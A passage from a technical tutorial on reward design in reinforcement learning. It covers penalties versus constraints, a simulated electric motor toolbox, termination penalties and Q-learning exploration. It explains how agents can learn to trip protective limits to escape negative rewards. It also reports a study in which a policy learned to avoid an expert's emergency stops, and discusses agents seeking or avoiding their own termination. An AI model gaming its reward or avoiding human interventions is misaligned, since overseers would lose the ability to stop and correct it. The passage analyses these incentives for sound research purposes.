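Damping is another remedy. Suppose the agent changes its hot time h by 0.05 × (4 − λ) each round, because one more unit of hot time raises its score by 4 − λ. If hot time starts at 0% with λ = 4 and η = 1, it swings between roughly 0% and 20% about every 28 rounds and never settles. Damping adds 10 × (h − 0.1) to the penalty per unit of hot time in each round, so the agent is penalized for the current violation as well as the accumulated ones. Hot time then passes 10% in the third round, peaks at 11.3% and settles back to 10%. Control engineers call this combination proportional-integral control. The same swings occur with multipliers in neural-network training.

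### Doubling the reward and reversing its sign

Suppose we redefine the unit of work so that easing earns 2 and pushing earns 6. The engine and the damage from heat are unchanged, but with w = 5, always easing now scores 2, the middle policy scores 14/3 − 5/3 = 3, and always pushing scores 1. The best policy moves from 0% hot time to 33%, because the weight at which pushing a cool engine stops improving the score has doubled from 4 to 8.

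The 10% limit needs no change. The best policy still pushes with probability 2/9, and the multiplier becomes 8 without anyone setting it. But training takes longer. With the same step size and starting point, λ takes 26 rounds instead of 12 to get high enough for the agent to ease for the first time.

A change in the engine itself has a similar effect. If better cooling halves the chance that a push heats a cool engine, to 0.25, each hot step brings in 8 units of work, so w = 5 now results in 20% hot time instead of none. The engineer may want this, since each hot step now brings in more work. But someone who promised a customer at most 10% hot time will need a new weight or a limit.

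As with the Bellman equations, reversing the sign of the whole objective makes no difference. Let the agent minimise the work it loses, compared with the maximum of 3, plus w times hot time. With w = 3:

| Policy | Penalised reward (maximise) | Lost work + 3 × hot (minimise) |
|---|---|---|
| Always ease | 1 | 2 |
| Push when cool, ease when hot | **1.33** | **1.67** |
| Always push | 0 | 3 |

Each number on the right is 3 minus the number on the left, so the cost version also jumps at w = 1 and w = 4.

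An agent that minimises heat without counting lost work will never push a cool engine, since it gains nothing from work. It still produces 1 unit per step in this problem, because easing is the lowest-output action available. If the agent could also switch the engine off, it would have no reason to prefer easing to switching it off. An agent that maximises work with a hot-time limit of 0% would keep the engine running.

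### The case for limits over penalties

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), a paper on training neural networks, argues that a fixed penalty is usually the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable. It gives three reasons, and the engine problem is a fair test of each.

One problem is that the right penalty weight may not exist. Their example minimises cos x for x between 0 and π/2, with sin x at or below some level between 0 and 1. With a weight below 1 on sin x, the best x is π/2, which breaks the limit. With a weight above 1, the best x is 0, which keeps sin x further below the limit than necessary and makes cos x as large as possible. This is similar to the engine's jump at w = 4 but worse, because the engine's 10% policy at least ties for the best score at w = 4, while the solution to their problem doesn't have the best score at any weight.

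The same thing happens if the engineer forbids randomising and gives the agent a third action, *cruise*, which does 1.3 units of work and heats a cool engine with probability 0.1. Cruising when cool and easing when hot gives 9.1% hot time and 1.27 units of work. This is the best policy within the limit that depends on neither chance nor time. But cruising adds only 3 units of work per hot step, while pushing adds 4. Any weight low enough to make cruising better than easing makes pushing better still, so no weight makes this policy the best choice. The multiplier run above would not find it either, because each round solves a penalty problem. With so few policies, the engineer can compare them directly. For larger systems, Szepesvári shows that even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that stays fast as the number of states grows.

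Ramirez and colleagues also object to penalties because the weights take a lot of work to tune. Their main evidence comes from classification, not reinforcement learning. In one task, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights across six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or below, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. When they used a multiplier instead and tried the same 20 values as its step size, 15 met the target. Accuracy was 84% at the target, against 74% for the closest penalty. They admit that a finer search might have found a penalty weight that worked. A finer search wouldn't help with the engine, because repeatedly halving the interval between 3.99 and 4.01 only locates the jump more precisely.

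Their last reason concerns accountability. Lowering a weight relaxes a safety requirement, but it looks like routine tuning. On the engine, a change from w = 4.5 to w = 3.5 might pass without comment in a list of settings, even though the engine goes from never running hot to running hot a third of the time. Raising a limit on hot time from 10% to 33% would be hard to miss. This argument is strong, although reporting the measured hot time next to the weight would address most of the concern.

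Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty suits a soft preference, or a quantity with no clear threshold. They also concede that constrained problems can be hard to solve, and that a model may meet a limit in training and break it on new data. Their criticism leaves out an older kind of penalty, which charges only for the violation. On the engine, that means scoring a policy by

$$\text{work} - w\,\max(0,\; h - 0.1).$$

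Up to 10% hot time, more pushing raises this score. Beyond 10%, each further hot step adds at most 4 units of work and a penalty of w, so the 2/9 policy scores highest for any w above 4. At w = 5 it scores 1.4, against 1.17 for the middle policy and 1 for always easing, and raising w to 500 changes nothing. So a fixed weight can produce exactly 10% hot time after all. But h is a long-run average of the whole policy, so the engineer can't calculate the penalty from one step and give it to the agent as a reward for that step.

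### Can one reward express every constrained goal?

That catch is part of a wider dispute. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed what is called the reward hypothesis, that everything people mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single number the agent receives. David Silver and colleagues later claimed that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) quotes and disputes that claim. For the engine, a weighted combination of work and heat is the ordinary penalty, and it can't single out 10% hot time.

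A better-designed fixed reward for each state and action wouldn't work either. With such a reward, at least one of the best policies never randomises, and the only policy of that kind that keeps this engine within the limit is to ease all the time. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows more generally that fixed rewards of this kind can't express the class of goals that depend on the share of time an agent spends in each state and action, which includes constrained problems. The penalty on excess hot time is such a goal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) also finds tasks that no reward based only on the latest step can express, and gives efficient algorithms that check whether a suitable reward exists for a task and construct one if it does. A reward that changes over time is less restricted, and the multiplier run met the limit on average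 because λ kept changing.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) lists five conditions that a person's preferences must meet for the reward hypothesis to hold. It shows that constrained goals can break two of them, independence and continuity, and the engine's 10% limit breaks both.

*Independence* says that if someone prefers A to B, mixing each with the same third option in the same proportion must not reverse the preference. Under the limit, always easing is preferred to the middle policy, which is hot too often. Suppose a weighted coin now selects always easing with probability 80%, whatever the engineer chooses, and the engineer's chosen policy otherwise. Choosing always easing gives 1 unit of work and no hot time. Choosing the middle policy gives 1.27 units and 6.7% hot time on average, which is within the limit, so the middle policy is now preferred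 and independence is violated.

*Continuity* requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. The limit violates this when A is the 2/9 policy, B is always easing and C is always pushing. The 2/9 policy already uses the whole allowance, so adding any chance of always pushing breaks the limit and makes the mixture worse than B. With no chance of always pushing, the mixture is the 2/9 policy, which is better than B, so no mixture is exactly as good as B.

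One can conclude either that the reward hypothesis is false or that a limit on an average is an odd thing to want. Bowling and colleagues state the conditions under which the hypothesis holds without choosing between these conclusions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that researchers should stay open to other ways of describing goals, because a single reward rules out goals that can't be compared or measured on one scale. For the engine, the answer depends on where the 10% comes from. If every hot step wears the engine equally, 10% is not a meaningful threshold, and a penalty correctly leads to always pushing the engine or never pushing it. If a warranty covers only engines that are hot at most 10% of the time, going over 10% loses the coverage, and a limit describes that better than any penalty weight.

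A limit that applies to each run separately is easier to express as a reward, provided the agent keeps count. Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, add the cost so far in a run to a learned estimate of the cost still to come, and multiply the reward by a factor that depends on the total:

$$f = \frac{b^d}{b^d-1}\Big[1 - b^{\,\text{total}-d}\Big].$$

With b = 3 and a limit of d = 10 hot steps, the factor is 0.89 at an estimated total of 8 hot steps, 0 at 10, −2 at 11 and −8 at 12. This gives a single reward, but the agent still needs a separate cost signal to compute it.

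This method relies on positive rewards. If an engineer writes the engine's reward as minus the lost work, easing earns −2 and pushing earns 0. At an estimated total of 11 hot steps, the factor of −2 turns the −2 for easing into +4, so the agent would do better over the limit than under it. Subtracting 3 from every reward would break the method, although it changes nothing in the ordinary penalty problem.

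### When no overheating is acceptable

The strongest argument for fixed penalties applies when the limit is zero, meaning that the system must never enter a set of failure states. For this case, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove in *Safe Value Functions* that, under mild assumptions, some finite penalty makes every best policy both safe and as productive as safety allows. Any larger penalty also works, so the designer only has to choose one that is high enough.

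If the engine must never be hot, the best permitted policy is always easing, and any penalty weight w above 4 selects it. A weight of 5 and a weight of a million give the same policy and the same 1 unit of work, so no multiplier is needed. Doubling the work reward doesn't change the policy either, if the weight was already well above 4.

Massiani and colleagues also show the limits of their result with a small example in which the permitted risk is above zero. The best policy in the example enters the failure state with probability 0.1. Only a penalty of exactly 10 makes that policy optimal, and at 10 every other probability scores the same, as in the engine's tie at w = 4. Their theorem is compatible with the argument for limits, because a large penalty can prevent heat entirely but can't hold it to a permitted amount above zero.

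How large is large enough depends mainly on delay. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) gives the agent a reward of −C at every step after it has entered an unsafe state, and compares the best reckless future with the worst safe one. Suppose an engine seizes H steps after some point of no return, such as losing its coolant. A reckless agent earns at most 3 per step until the engine seizes and −C per step from then on, while a safe agent earns at least 1 per step for ever. With discounting, safety wins if

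$$\frac{3(1-\gamma^H) - C\gamma^H}{1-\gamma} < \frac{1}{1-\gamma}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad C > \frac{2}{\gamma^H} - 3.$$

With γ = 0.99, the penalty C must exceed about 2.5 if the engine seizes after 100 steps, about 301 after 500 and about 46,000 after 1,000. Massiani and colleagues find the same exponential growth and advise penalising the earliest event that makes failure inevitable. In this engine that event is losing the coolant, and penalising it removes the delay.

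The rest of the reward also affects how large the failure penalty has to be. For a simulated satellite that had to stay within a band of distances from the planet, Massiani and colleagues found that any penalty above zero was enough when the only reward was for holding the target position at rest. When they rewarded the satellite for being near that position at any speed, the failure penalty had to reach 111. When they instead penalized high speed and thruster use, it had to reach 136. Small routine penalties can make failure more attractive because failure ends them. The same problem arises with penalties applied when an episode ends early.

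A very large penalty can also make learning harder, because the agent may explore poorly or the numerical problem may be badly scaled, so Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice. Their proof assumes that actions have predictable effects and that the agent computes values exactly, and they leave open whether it carries over to neural networks. The proof also assumes that some policy can avoid failure altogether. If easing heated a cool engine 1% of the time, even the most careful policy would leave it hot about 1% of the time. With a large fixed penalty, the best policy would still be to ease always, and nothing would show that the requirement was impossible to meet. With a limit of zero, the multiplier would grow forever, and Ramirez and colleagues recommend treating this as a warning that no policy can meet the limit.

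## A simulated electric motor and the option of ending the episode

The small engine ran day and night, so nothing the agent did could end its task. A real electric motor can stop, because protective equipment cuts the power when the current passes a safe level. In a simulation that copies this, the agent can end the episode by driving the current too high, and no reward or penalty counts after that. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which behavior is best in an endless task, but here it can determine whether the agent learns to keep the motor running or to shut it down.

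### The gym-electric-motor toolbox

*Towards a Reinforcement Learning Environment Toolbox for Intelligent Electric Motor Control* (Traue, Book and colleagues, 2019) introduced gym-electric-motor, a free Python package from Paderborn University that simulates motors for reinforcement learning. At each step (0.1 milliseconds in the paper's main example), the agent chooses a duty cycle, the fraction of time for which a power converter connects the motor to its supply. The package then solves the motor's equations for the new current, torque and speed, and computes a reward by comparing the result with the target values.

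An episode ends after a fixed number of steps, or as soon as any quantity passes its limit. The user sets the limits as a multiple of the motor's nominal values. Similarly, *Flip Stunts on Bicycle Robots using Iterative Motion Imitation* (2026) counts exceeding a real robot's current limit as a failure from which the robot can't recover, because doing so triggers a protective shutdown of the hardware.

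Traue and colleagues explain the limits by the damage that excessive heat can do, but the 2019 motor models don't include temperature as a state, so a limit on current replaces a limit on temperature. The controller therefore has to respond much faster than it would to control temperature. When the example motor is at rest, its resistance and inductance give the current a time constant of about 2 milliseconds, whereas a winding's temperature has a time constant of minutes.

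The package is still under development. Version 2.0.0 (gym-electric-motor, 2023) adopted Gymnasium, a common interface between learning agents and simulated tasks. Version 3.0.3, from around the end of 2025, added a motor with two sets of three-phase windings and a predictive controller for two types of motor, according to ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Gym Electric Motor*. Balakrishna et al. (2021) mention the package's use in graduate courses on reinforcement learning in *gym-electric-motor (GEM)*.

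### When tripping the protection pays

The toolbox's basic reward is the negative of the tracking error. For a single quantity such as speed, it runs from −1 for the largest error to 0 for perfect tracking. A shifted version adds 1, so it runs from 0 to 1. Traue and colleagues offer both because some agents learn differently from positive and negative rewards. They also warn that if rewards are negative and the penalty for breaking a limit is too small, an agent could try to end its episodes by breaking one.

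Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 follows the target speed with a steady error of 0.25, for a reward of −0.25 per step. If it continues forever, its return is −0.25/(1 − 0.99) = −25. If breaking a limit ends the episode with a reward of −10, the agent gets a higher return by pushing the current over its limit and tripping the protection.

The toolbox offers a penalty that removes this incentive:

$$r_{\text{final}} = -\frac{1}{1-\gamma},$$

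which is −100 for γ = 0.99. An agent that earned the worst possible reward, −1, at every step for ever would also get −100, so carrying on can't be worse than tripping. With the shifted reward, an error of 0.25 earns 0.75 per step. Carrying on is then worth 75 and stopping is worth 0, so no penalty is necessary.

| Reward per step | Agent's γ | Final reward | Carrying on | Tripping | Better choice |
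|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.99 | 0 | −25 | 0 | Trip |
| −0.25 | 0.99 | −10 | −25 | −10 | Trip |
| −0.25 | 0.99 | −100 | −25 | −100 | Carry on |
| −0.25 | 0.999 | −100 | −250 | −100 | Trip |
| +0.75 | 0.99 | 0 | 75 | 0 | Carry on |
| +0.75 | 0.999 | 0 | 750 | 0 | Carry on |

The penalty of −100 fails when the agent's γ is 0.999, because the formula works only if it uses the agent's discount factor. This mistake is easy to make because the penalty's discount factor defaults to 0.9, according to the current gym-electric-motor documentation for *Weighted Sum of Errors*, which notes that it should equal the agent's. Someone who leaves the default gets a penalty of −10, and an agent with γ = 0.99 can then get a higher return by ending the episode than by continuing.

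With a penalty of −10 and γ = 0.99, tripping gives a better return than continuing only while the error is above 0.1. A well-trained agent with an error of 0.04 would get −4 by continuing, so the best policy is still to follow the target. But an agent at the start of training can't yet track that well. In Traue and colleagues' experiment, the mean error began at 0.25. An agent that learns to trip at that stage has very short episodes from then on, so it gets little practice at tracking.

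Adding 1 to every reward helps because the agent collects the extra 1 only while the motor runs. If the motor trips at step T, the shifted return is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t (r_t+1) \;=\; \Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t \;-\; \frac{\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}\Big] + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

The square bracket is the return from the negative reward with the toolbox's penalty at step T, and the last term is the same for every policy. The shifted reward and the penalty of −1/(1−γ) therefore rank all policies in the same order, and an engineer can use either. The shift is more convenient because the engineer doesn't have to enter the agent's γ a second time. However, the added constant has to be large enough. If it were 0.2 instead of 1, an error of 0.25 would earn −0.05 per step, and tripping with no penalty would still be the better choice.

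An episode that reaches its step limit is different, because the motor could have kept running. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes the usual distinction. After a *termination*, the agent counts no future reward, while after a *truncation* the episode stops but the critic, the learned estimate of future return, still uses the next state. The paper studies a policy that an expert can interrupt with an emergency stop. When the researchers treated each stop as a termination, the policy learned to avoid stops even though the added reward was zero everywhere, and its success rate collapsed. They used truncation instead. For the motor, a trip should count as a termination because the power goes off, and the step limit should count as a truncation.

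### Choosing the size of the penalty

A designer could make the final penalty enormous. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) looked for the smallest penalty that is enough to make the agent avoid unsafe states. Their simplest example is a chain of four states in which each move gives a reward of −1. The goal is two moves from the start and an unsafe end state is one move away, so the policy with the highest total reward goes straight to the unsafe state. If the reward for reaching that state is below −2, the best policy goes to the goal instead.

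Their general formula covers tasks without discounting that always reach some end:

$$\bar R = (R_{\min}-R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}.$$

Here $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest rewards, D is the longest average time to reach an end under any policy the formula covers, and C measures how strongly the agent's choices affect whether it ends safely. In the chain without randomness, D is 2 and C is 1, so the formula gives −2. The toolbox's formula has the same form, with 1/(1−γ) = 100 steps in place of D. When chance affects the outcome more, C is smaller and the formula gives a larger penalty.

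Nangue Tasse and colleagues also tested penalties from 0 to −5 in a small grid where the agent had to avoid lava and one move in four was random. Small penalties led to more failures, and large ones made training take longer. Their practical method lets the agent set the penalty from the lowest and highest values it has estimated so far. For a motor, the method would use the agent's discount factor, although their proof doesn't cover discounted tasks.

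The current toolbox can also penalise the agent before the motor trips. It multiplies the normal reward by 1 − d and adds d times the violation penalty, where d is the degree of violation, from 0 for none to 1 for one that requires a reset. This looks like a sensible early warning, but it can bring the trap back. With a violation penalty of −100, an error of 0.25 and d = 0.1, each step earns

$$0.9\times(-0.25) + 0.1\times(-100) \approx -10.2.$$

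If the agent needs eight steps (only 0.8 milliseconds) or more to get back within the limits, it gets a higher return by tripping at once and taking the −100 penalty. The default penalty equals the worst possible return for an agent that stays within the limits, but recovering slowly from a mild violation can give an even lower return. Routine penalties caused a similar problem for Massiani and colleagues' satellite.

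### Ten agents on a simulated motor

Traue and colleagues trained ten agents to control the speed of a series motor, in which one current flows through both the rotor and the field windings. They used a standard algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains one neural network to choose actions and another to estimate their value. They added random noise to the actions so that the agents would explore. Training lasted 7.5 million steps, or 12.5 minutes of motor time, in episodes of up to one second. They used the shifted reward, so the agents gained nothing simply by ending an episode early.

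The agents still broke the limits at a roughly constant rate throughout training, even though their tracking improved. The mean error fell from 0.25 to 0.04 after 3 million steps, then gradually rose to 0.059.

In 100 test runs, the trained agent had a mean error of 0.0631, almost twice the 0.0323 of a conventional controller with an inner loop for current and an outer loop for speed. Traue and colleagues nevertheless describe the two as similar in quality because the errors have the same order of magnitude.

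Traue and colleagues suggest that exploration noise may have caused the violations. The motor speeds up fastest at the maximum permitted current, and once an agent has learned to run at that limit, a little noise is enough to push the current over it. This fits one recorded episode, after 5.9 million training steps, in which the current exceeded its limit just after the target speed rose sharply. But the noise weakened during training, so violations should have become less frequent unless the agents were also moving closer to the limit. Counting violations with the noise switched off would help to separate the two effects, but they don't report such a count.

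The reward may also be partly responsible. Ending the episode penalizes a violation without forbidding it, and with steps this short the penalty is small. Suppose γ = 0.99 and an agent that stays well below the current limit has a steady error of 0.06, which gives it a discounted return of 94. If running at the limit would reduce the error to 0.05, the agent gains from doing so as long as the motor trips less often than once every 9,400 steps, or about once a second. With γ = 0.999 the threshold is about once every nine seconds, which would still make a real motor useless. An engineer who uses termination to protect a motor therefore has to check how often the trained agent trips it, because giving the reward the correct sign doesn't ensure that trips are rare.

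### An ideal agent and the zero after death

The incentive to end an episode can also arise without motors or neural networks. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove a general version for an ideal agent that knows exactly how its environment responds and always picks the action with the highest expected return. In their model, the probabilities of everything the agent might observe next can add up to less than 1. They interpret the missing probability as the chance of death, after which the agent observes nothing and takes no more actions, as when a trip ends a motor controller's episode.

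They prove that if rewards are bounded and never negative, the agent will not take an action that leads to certain, immediate death. They also prove that if all rewards are negative, it will take such an action whenever one is available. Both theorems assume that the agent always has some action whose value isn't zero.

In the proof, the agent values an action by multiplying the probability of each possible next observation by the reward plus the future value that follows, then adding up the results. If an action makes death certain, all of these probabilities are zero, so its value is 0 whatever the rewards are. If rewards are never negative, no action can be worth less than 0, so any action with a nonzero value is worth more than dying. If all rewards are negative, every action that might let the agent survive is worth less than 0, and therefore less than dying.

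This zero applies even if nobody writes it into the reward. Martin and colleagues show that death, as they define it, is equivalent to entering a state that earns 0 at every step for ever. Adding a constant to the rewards changes what the agent earns while it is alive but does not change this zero. A designer can avoid this mismatch by modelling death as an explicit state with its own reward and shifting that reward along with the others. In effect, the toolbox's penalty gives the tripped motor a reward of −1 per step for ever. Tripping is then worth −100 and carrying on −25. Adding 1 to every reward, including those of the tripped motor, changes these values to 0 and 75, so the gap remains 75.

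Designers also use zero reward deliberately. *DeepMimic* (2018) trained simulated characters to imitate recorded movements. When a character fell, the episode ended and the character got zero reward for the remaining time. This discourages falling if staying upright earns more than zero. Ending the episode also helped because much of the early training data would otherwise have come from characters struggling on the ground.

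The self-preservation theorem covers only *certain* death. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example with a safe action that earns 1 and a risky action that earns 2 with probability 0.5 and otherwise ends everything. The first reward has weight 1/2, and each later reward has half the weight of the one before. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3, so the agent stays safe. But if the risky action earned 4, always choosing it would be worth 4/3, and the ideal agent would accept an even chance of death at every step. An agent that runs a motor at its current limit makes the same kind of trade.

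Wyeth and Hutter also question whether missing probability means death. Their paper concerns AIXI, a theoretical agent that learns by weighing every computable hypothesis about its environment. Some of those hypotheses stop making predictions, and Wyeth and Hutter find it equally natural to treat the missing probability as ignorance. This is a reasonable objection to the theory of AIXI, but it doesn't apply to the motor, because there a program does end the episode.

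Martin and colleagues caution that their ideal agents can't be computed and that real ones may behave differently. Experiments in imitation learning, where an agent works out a reward from demonstrations, do show the predicted biases. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) compared positive and negative rewards on several goal-reaching tasks. With positive rewards, the agents failed every task and kept going until time ran out, because finishing would have stopped the rewards. Negative rewards worked well where only success ended the episode. In a task that could also end in other ways, agents trained on negative rewards had shorter episodes but succeeded less often than agents trained on rewards that could be positive or negative.

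The +1 shift suits the motor because its task has no goal that ends the episode. With the same shift, a robot that has to reach a charging station could learn to wander until the time limit. *DERAIL* (2020) checks for this kind of bias with two copies of a tiny task, one in which every reward is +1 and one in which every reward is −1. An algorithm that always prefers to end early does well on the negative copy and badly on the positive one.

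Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that negative rewards could serve as a safety device for very capable AI systems. An agent that seeks to end its own existence would shut itself down once it was competent enough, before it could improve itself further. They concede that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk. The motor is a small example of that risk, because the agent can end the episode only by breaking a limit that protects the equipment.

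### Limiting how often the motor is hot

In *Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Qin, Chen and Fan (2021) adapted the motor simulation and made temperature part of the state. The agent's reward was the negative speed error, and a separate constraint limited how often the motor was in hot states.

The constraint applies to a quantity that they call the density of a state, which is the expected number of visits to that state, with later visits discounted:

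$$\rho^\pi(s) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t = s).$$

With γ = 0.99, the densities of all the states add up to 100, so a density of 5 means 5% of discounted time. The designer can set an upper and a lower limit on the density of each state. For a motor, the upper limits could be 5 between 110 and 120 °C, 1 between 120 and 130 °C, and 0 above 130 °C. As with a cost limit, overheating late in an episode can go undetected because discounting reduces its weight.

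The method extends the multiplier from one price for all heat to a separate price for each state. In each round it

1. subtracts the current multipliers from the reward in the states that have an upper limit,
2. trains a policy on the adjusted reward with an ordinary algorithm,
3. runs the policy and estimates the density of each state, and
4. raises each multiplier whose limit the policy exceeded and lowers the others, though never below zero.

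If the policy reached a density of 8 in the lowest hot band and 0.5 in the middle one, the first multiplier would rise in proportion to the excess of 3 and the second would fall in proportion to the slack of 0.5. With continuous temperatures, the method updates the multipliers at sample points and interpolates between them. Over many rounds, it builds a curve of multipliers against temperature that an engineer would otherwise have to draw by hand.

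Qin and colleagues object to ordinary cost limits mainly because somebody has to choose the cost function. A simple one may perform poorly, while a sophisticated one may have no clear physical meaning, in which case keeping its total under a limit guarantees little about the machine. Different tasks also tend to need different cost functions, so the tuning has to be repeated. The two engine traces illustrate the problem, since their ranking changed with the cost function. Density limits still require judgement, but the engineer decides how much time to allow at each temperature instead.

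They argue that density limits are also more general than cost limits. The total of any cost is the sum of each state's density times its cost, so a method that controls densities can also enforce a cost limit. A cost that is 1 in a single state and 0 elsewhere can limit that state's density, but limiting every state separately would take one cost function per state, and infinitely many if temperature is continuous. The practical advantage is smaller for a motor with three temperature bands, which need only three cost signals, and a constrained Markov decision process can handle that many.

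A cost limit on total wear, unlike separate limits for each temperature band, lets a motor spend more time at 130 °C if it spends less at 120 °C. If the concern is cumulative ageing of the insulation, that trade is correct, and an ageing cost models it better than fixed allowances for each temperature.

The order of the updates may also cause trouble. Each round trains a new policy before the multipliers change, as in the small engine problem, where the policy kept jumping between extremes. Qin and colleagues prove that their method comes close to the best solution even when the training in each round is imperfect. The proof assumes that the objective is strongly convex, meaning curved enough to have a single best answer that moves smoothly as the multipliers change. Total reward is linear in the densities, so it lacks this curvature. They propose adding a term that supplies it, and without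 that term the proof doesn't rule out the jumping.

On the motor, the method earned the highest reward of the constrained methods the researchers compared while respecting the density limit, averaged over ten trials. For the cost-based methods, the researchers converted the density limits into equivalent cost limits. In the recorded behaviour, the agent increased the duty cycle as the target speed rose, and the motor warmed up. When the motor became too hot, the agent cut the duty cycle even though the target was still high, then sped the motor up again after it cooled.

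Reward constrained policy optimisation, a rival method that adds a cost to the reward through a single multiplier, stopped increasing the duty cycle but didn't reduce it. The motor stayed hot and broke the density limit. No official code was available for this method, so Qin and colleagues wrote their own version and checked that it matched the published performance. Plain DDPG, which had no constraint, kept increasing the duty cycle regardless of the heat.

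The method does not guarantee that the motor stays within its limits during training, and Qin and colleagues saw occasional violations in the early rounds. All the multipliers start at zero, so the first policy trains with no penalty for heat. A real motor would need its protective cut-out to stop those runs, and each trip would end an episode. If the reward were the negative speed error, the engineer would also need a final penalty large enough to keep the agent from tripping the motor to avoid further negative rewards.

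## Route finding with Q-learning and the effect of sign on exploration

The motor agents stored what they learned in neural networks, which makes it hard to trace how a reward changes behaviour. A route-finding agent on a small map can instead use a table with one number for each action in each place. The table shows an effect of sign that is not visible in the Bellman equations. Writing the task with costs can leave the best route unchanged but affect whether the agent finds it in a hundred steps or in thousands.

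### How Q-learning fills in its table

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in his 1989 doctoral thesis, keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the action value from the Bellman equation for every state and action. Each step updates one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Big]$$

Here s′ is the next state and α, between 0 and 1, is the learning rate. Suppose an entry is 12, the reward is 1, the best entry in the next state is 20, and γ = 0.9. The update target is 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19, so with α = 0.1 the entry moves a tenth of the way there, from 12 to 12.7.

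The agent normally takes the action with the highest entry in the Q-table. Many designers add ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε. They also have to fill the table before the first step, usually with zeros.

### A reward at the goal or a cost for each step

A designer can ask for the shortest route in two ways. The agent can receive 1 on reaching the goal and 0 before that, with discounting so that earlier arrival is worth more. Or it can receive −1 for every action until it arrives.

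An agent with no prior knowledge can need exponentially many steps to reach a goal, even on a map where every action has a predictable effect. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a simple change in the task's representation or in the initial estimates removes the problem. They extended the analysis in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (1996). Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, summarise the result for a table of estimates that starts at zero. Learning time can grow exponentially with the number of states |S| if the only reward is at the goal, but if each action has a cost of 1, it grows at most in proportion to |A||S|², where |A| is the number of actions.

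A chain of ten steps shows why. In each state, one action moves the agent a step closer to the goal and the other sends it back to the start. With a reward only at the goal, every update before the first success replaces 0 with 0, so the agent keeps choosing at random. It needs ten correct choices in a row, which takes

$$2^{11} - 2 = 2{,}046$$

steps on average. Even then it has learned only the last step of the route, and the information moves back by one state per success. With α = 1 and random choices only between tied actions, it takes ten successes and about 4,100 steps on average before the table shows the whole route.

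With −1 per action, the first wrong move lowers its own entry to −1, while the untried action stays at 0 and looks better. The agent therefore tries it next. Entries for returning to the start keep falling, because the start itself turns out to be far from the goal. With α = 1 and no discounting, and with every tie going to the wrong action, the agent still reaches the goal quickly:

| Steps in the chain | Random choice, average | Cost of 1 per action, ties go wrong |
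|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62 | 25 |
| 8 | 510 | 53 |
| 10 | 2,046 | 90 |

A chain of 20 steps would take more than two million random steps, while |A||S|² would only roughly quadruple.

The map also matters. Sowerby and colleagues used a chain of 60 states in which a wrong move sets the agent back only one place, so random choice would reach the far end in about 3,500 steps. The step cost still led to faster learning than the goal reward. They measured the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the next best. It was about 0.0024 with the goal reward and 0.0485 with the step cost, so errors in the estimates were less likely to hide the right action when the step cost was used.

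The results are less clear with neural networks. In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated two-jointed arm to reach a target, using either a reward of −1 per step or a guiding reward based on its distance from the target. The agents with the guiding reward learned faster, but after training, those with −1 per step reached the target about three times as fast on the easy version of the task and twice as fast on the hard one.

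Success with a step cost depended on how often the untrained agent hit the target by chance. Vasan and colleagues decided that ten hits in 20,000 steps were enough, and adjusted the time limit to get them. With that rule, four real robots each learned to reach targets from camera images within two to three hours. So a neural-network agent with a step cost still has to find the goal by chance, whereas in the chain the step cost removes that need.

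### Why negative rewards encourage exploration

The step cost encourages exploration because an initial estimate of zero is optimistic when every return is negative. In an endless discounted task, the size of this effect can be calculated exactly.

Suppose agent A receives r + b at each step and starts with every entry at 0. Agent B receives r and starts with every entry at −k, where k = b/(1−γ). At the start, each of A's entries is k higher than B's. If both then have the same experience, the figure towards which A moves its entry is

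$$r + b + \gamma\big(\max Q_B + k\big) = r + \gamma \max Q_B + k,$$

because b + γk = k. That is B's figure plus k, so the gap between the tables never changes. Both agents rank the actions in the same order and behave identically.

Adding b to every reward is therefore equivalent to lowering the initial estimates by b/(1−γ). With b = −1 and γ = 0.99, this is like starting every entry in the Q-table at +100. For an engine whose reward runs from 0 to 1, 100 is the highest possible return, so every untried throttle setting starts with the highest estimate it could deserve.

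Suppose half throttle earns 0.6 and full throttle earns 0.9, in an engine whose state doesn't change. If an agent with α = 0.1 tries half throttle first, the entry for half throttle rises to 0.06. The entry for full throttle is still 0, so an agent that always takes the highest entry never tries it. If 1 is subtracted from both rewards, the first try lowers the entry for half throttle to −0.04, and the agent switches to full throttle. It keeps trying both until it settles on full throttle.

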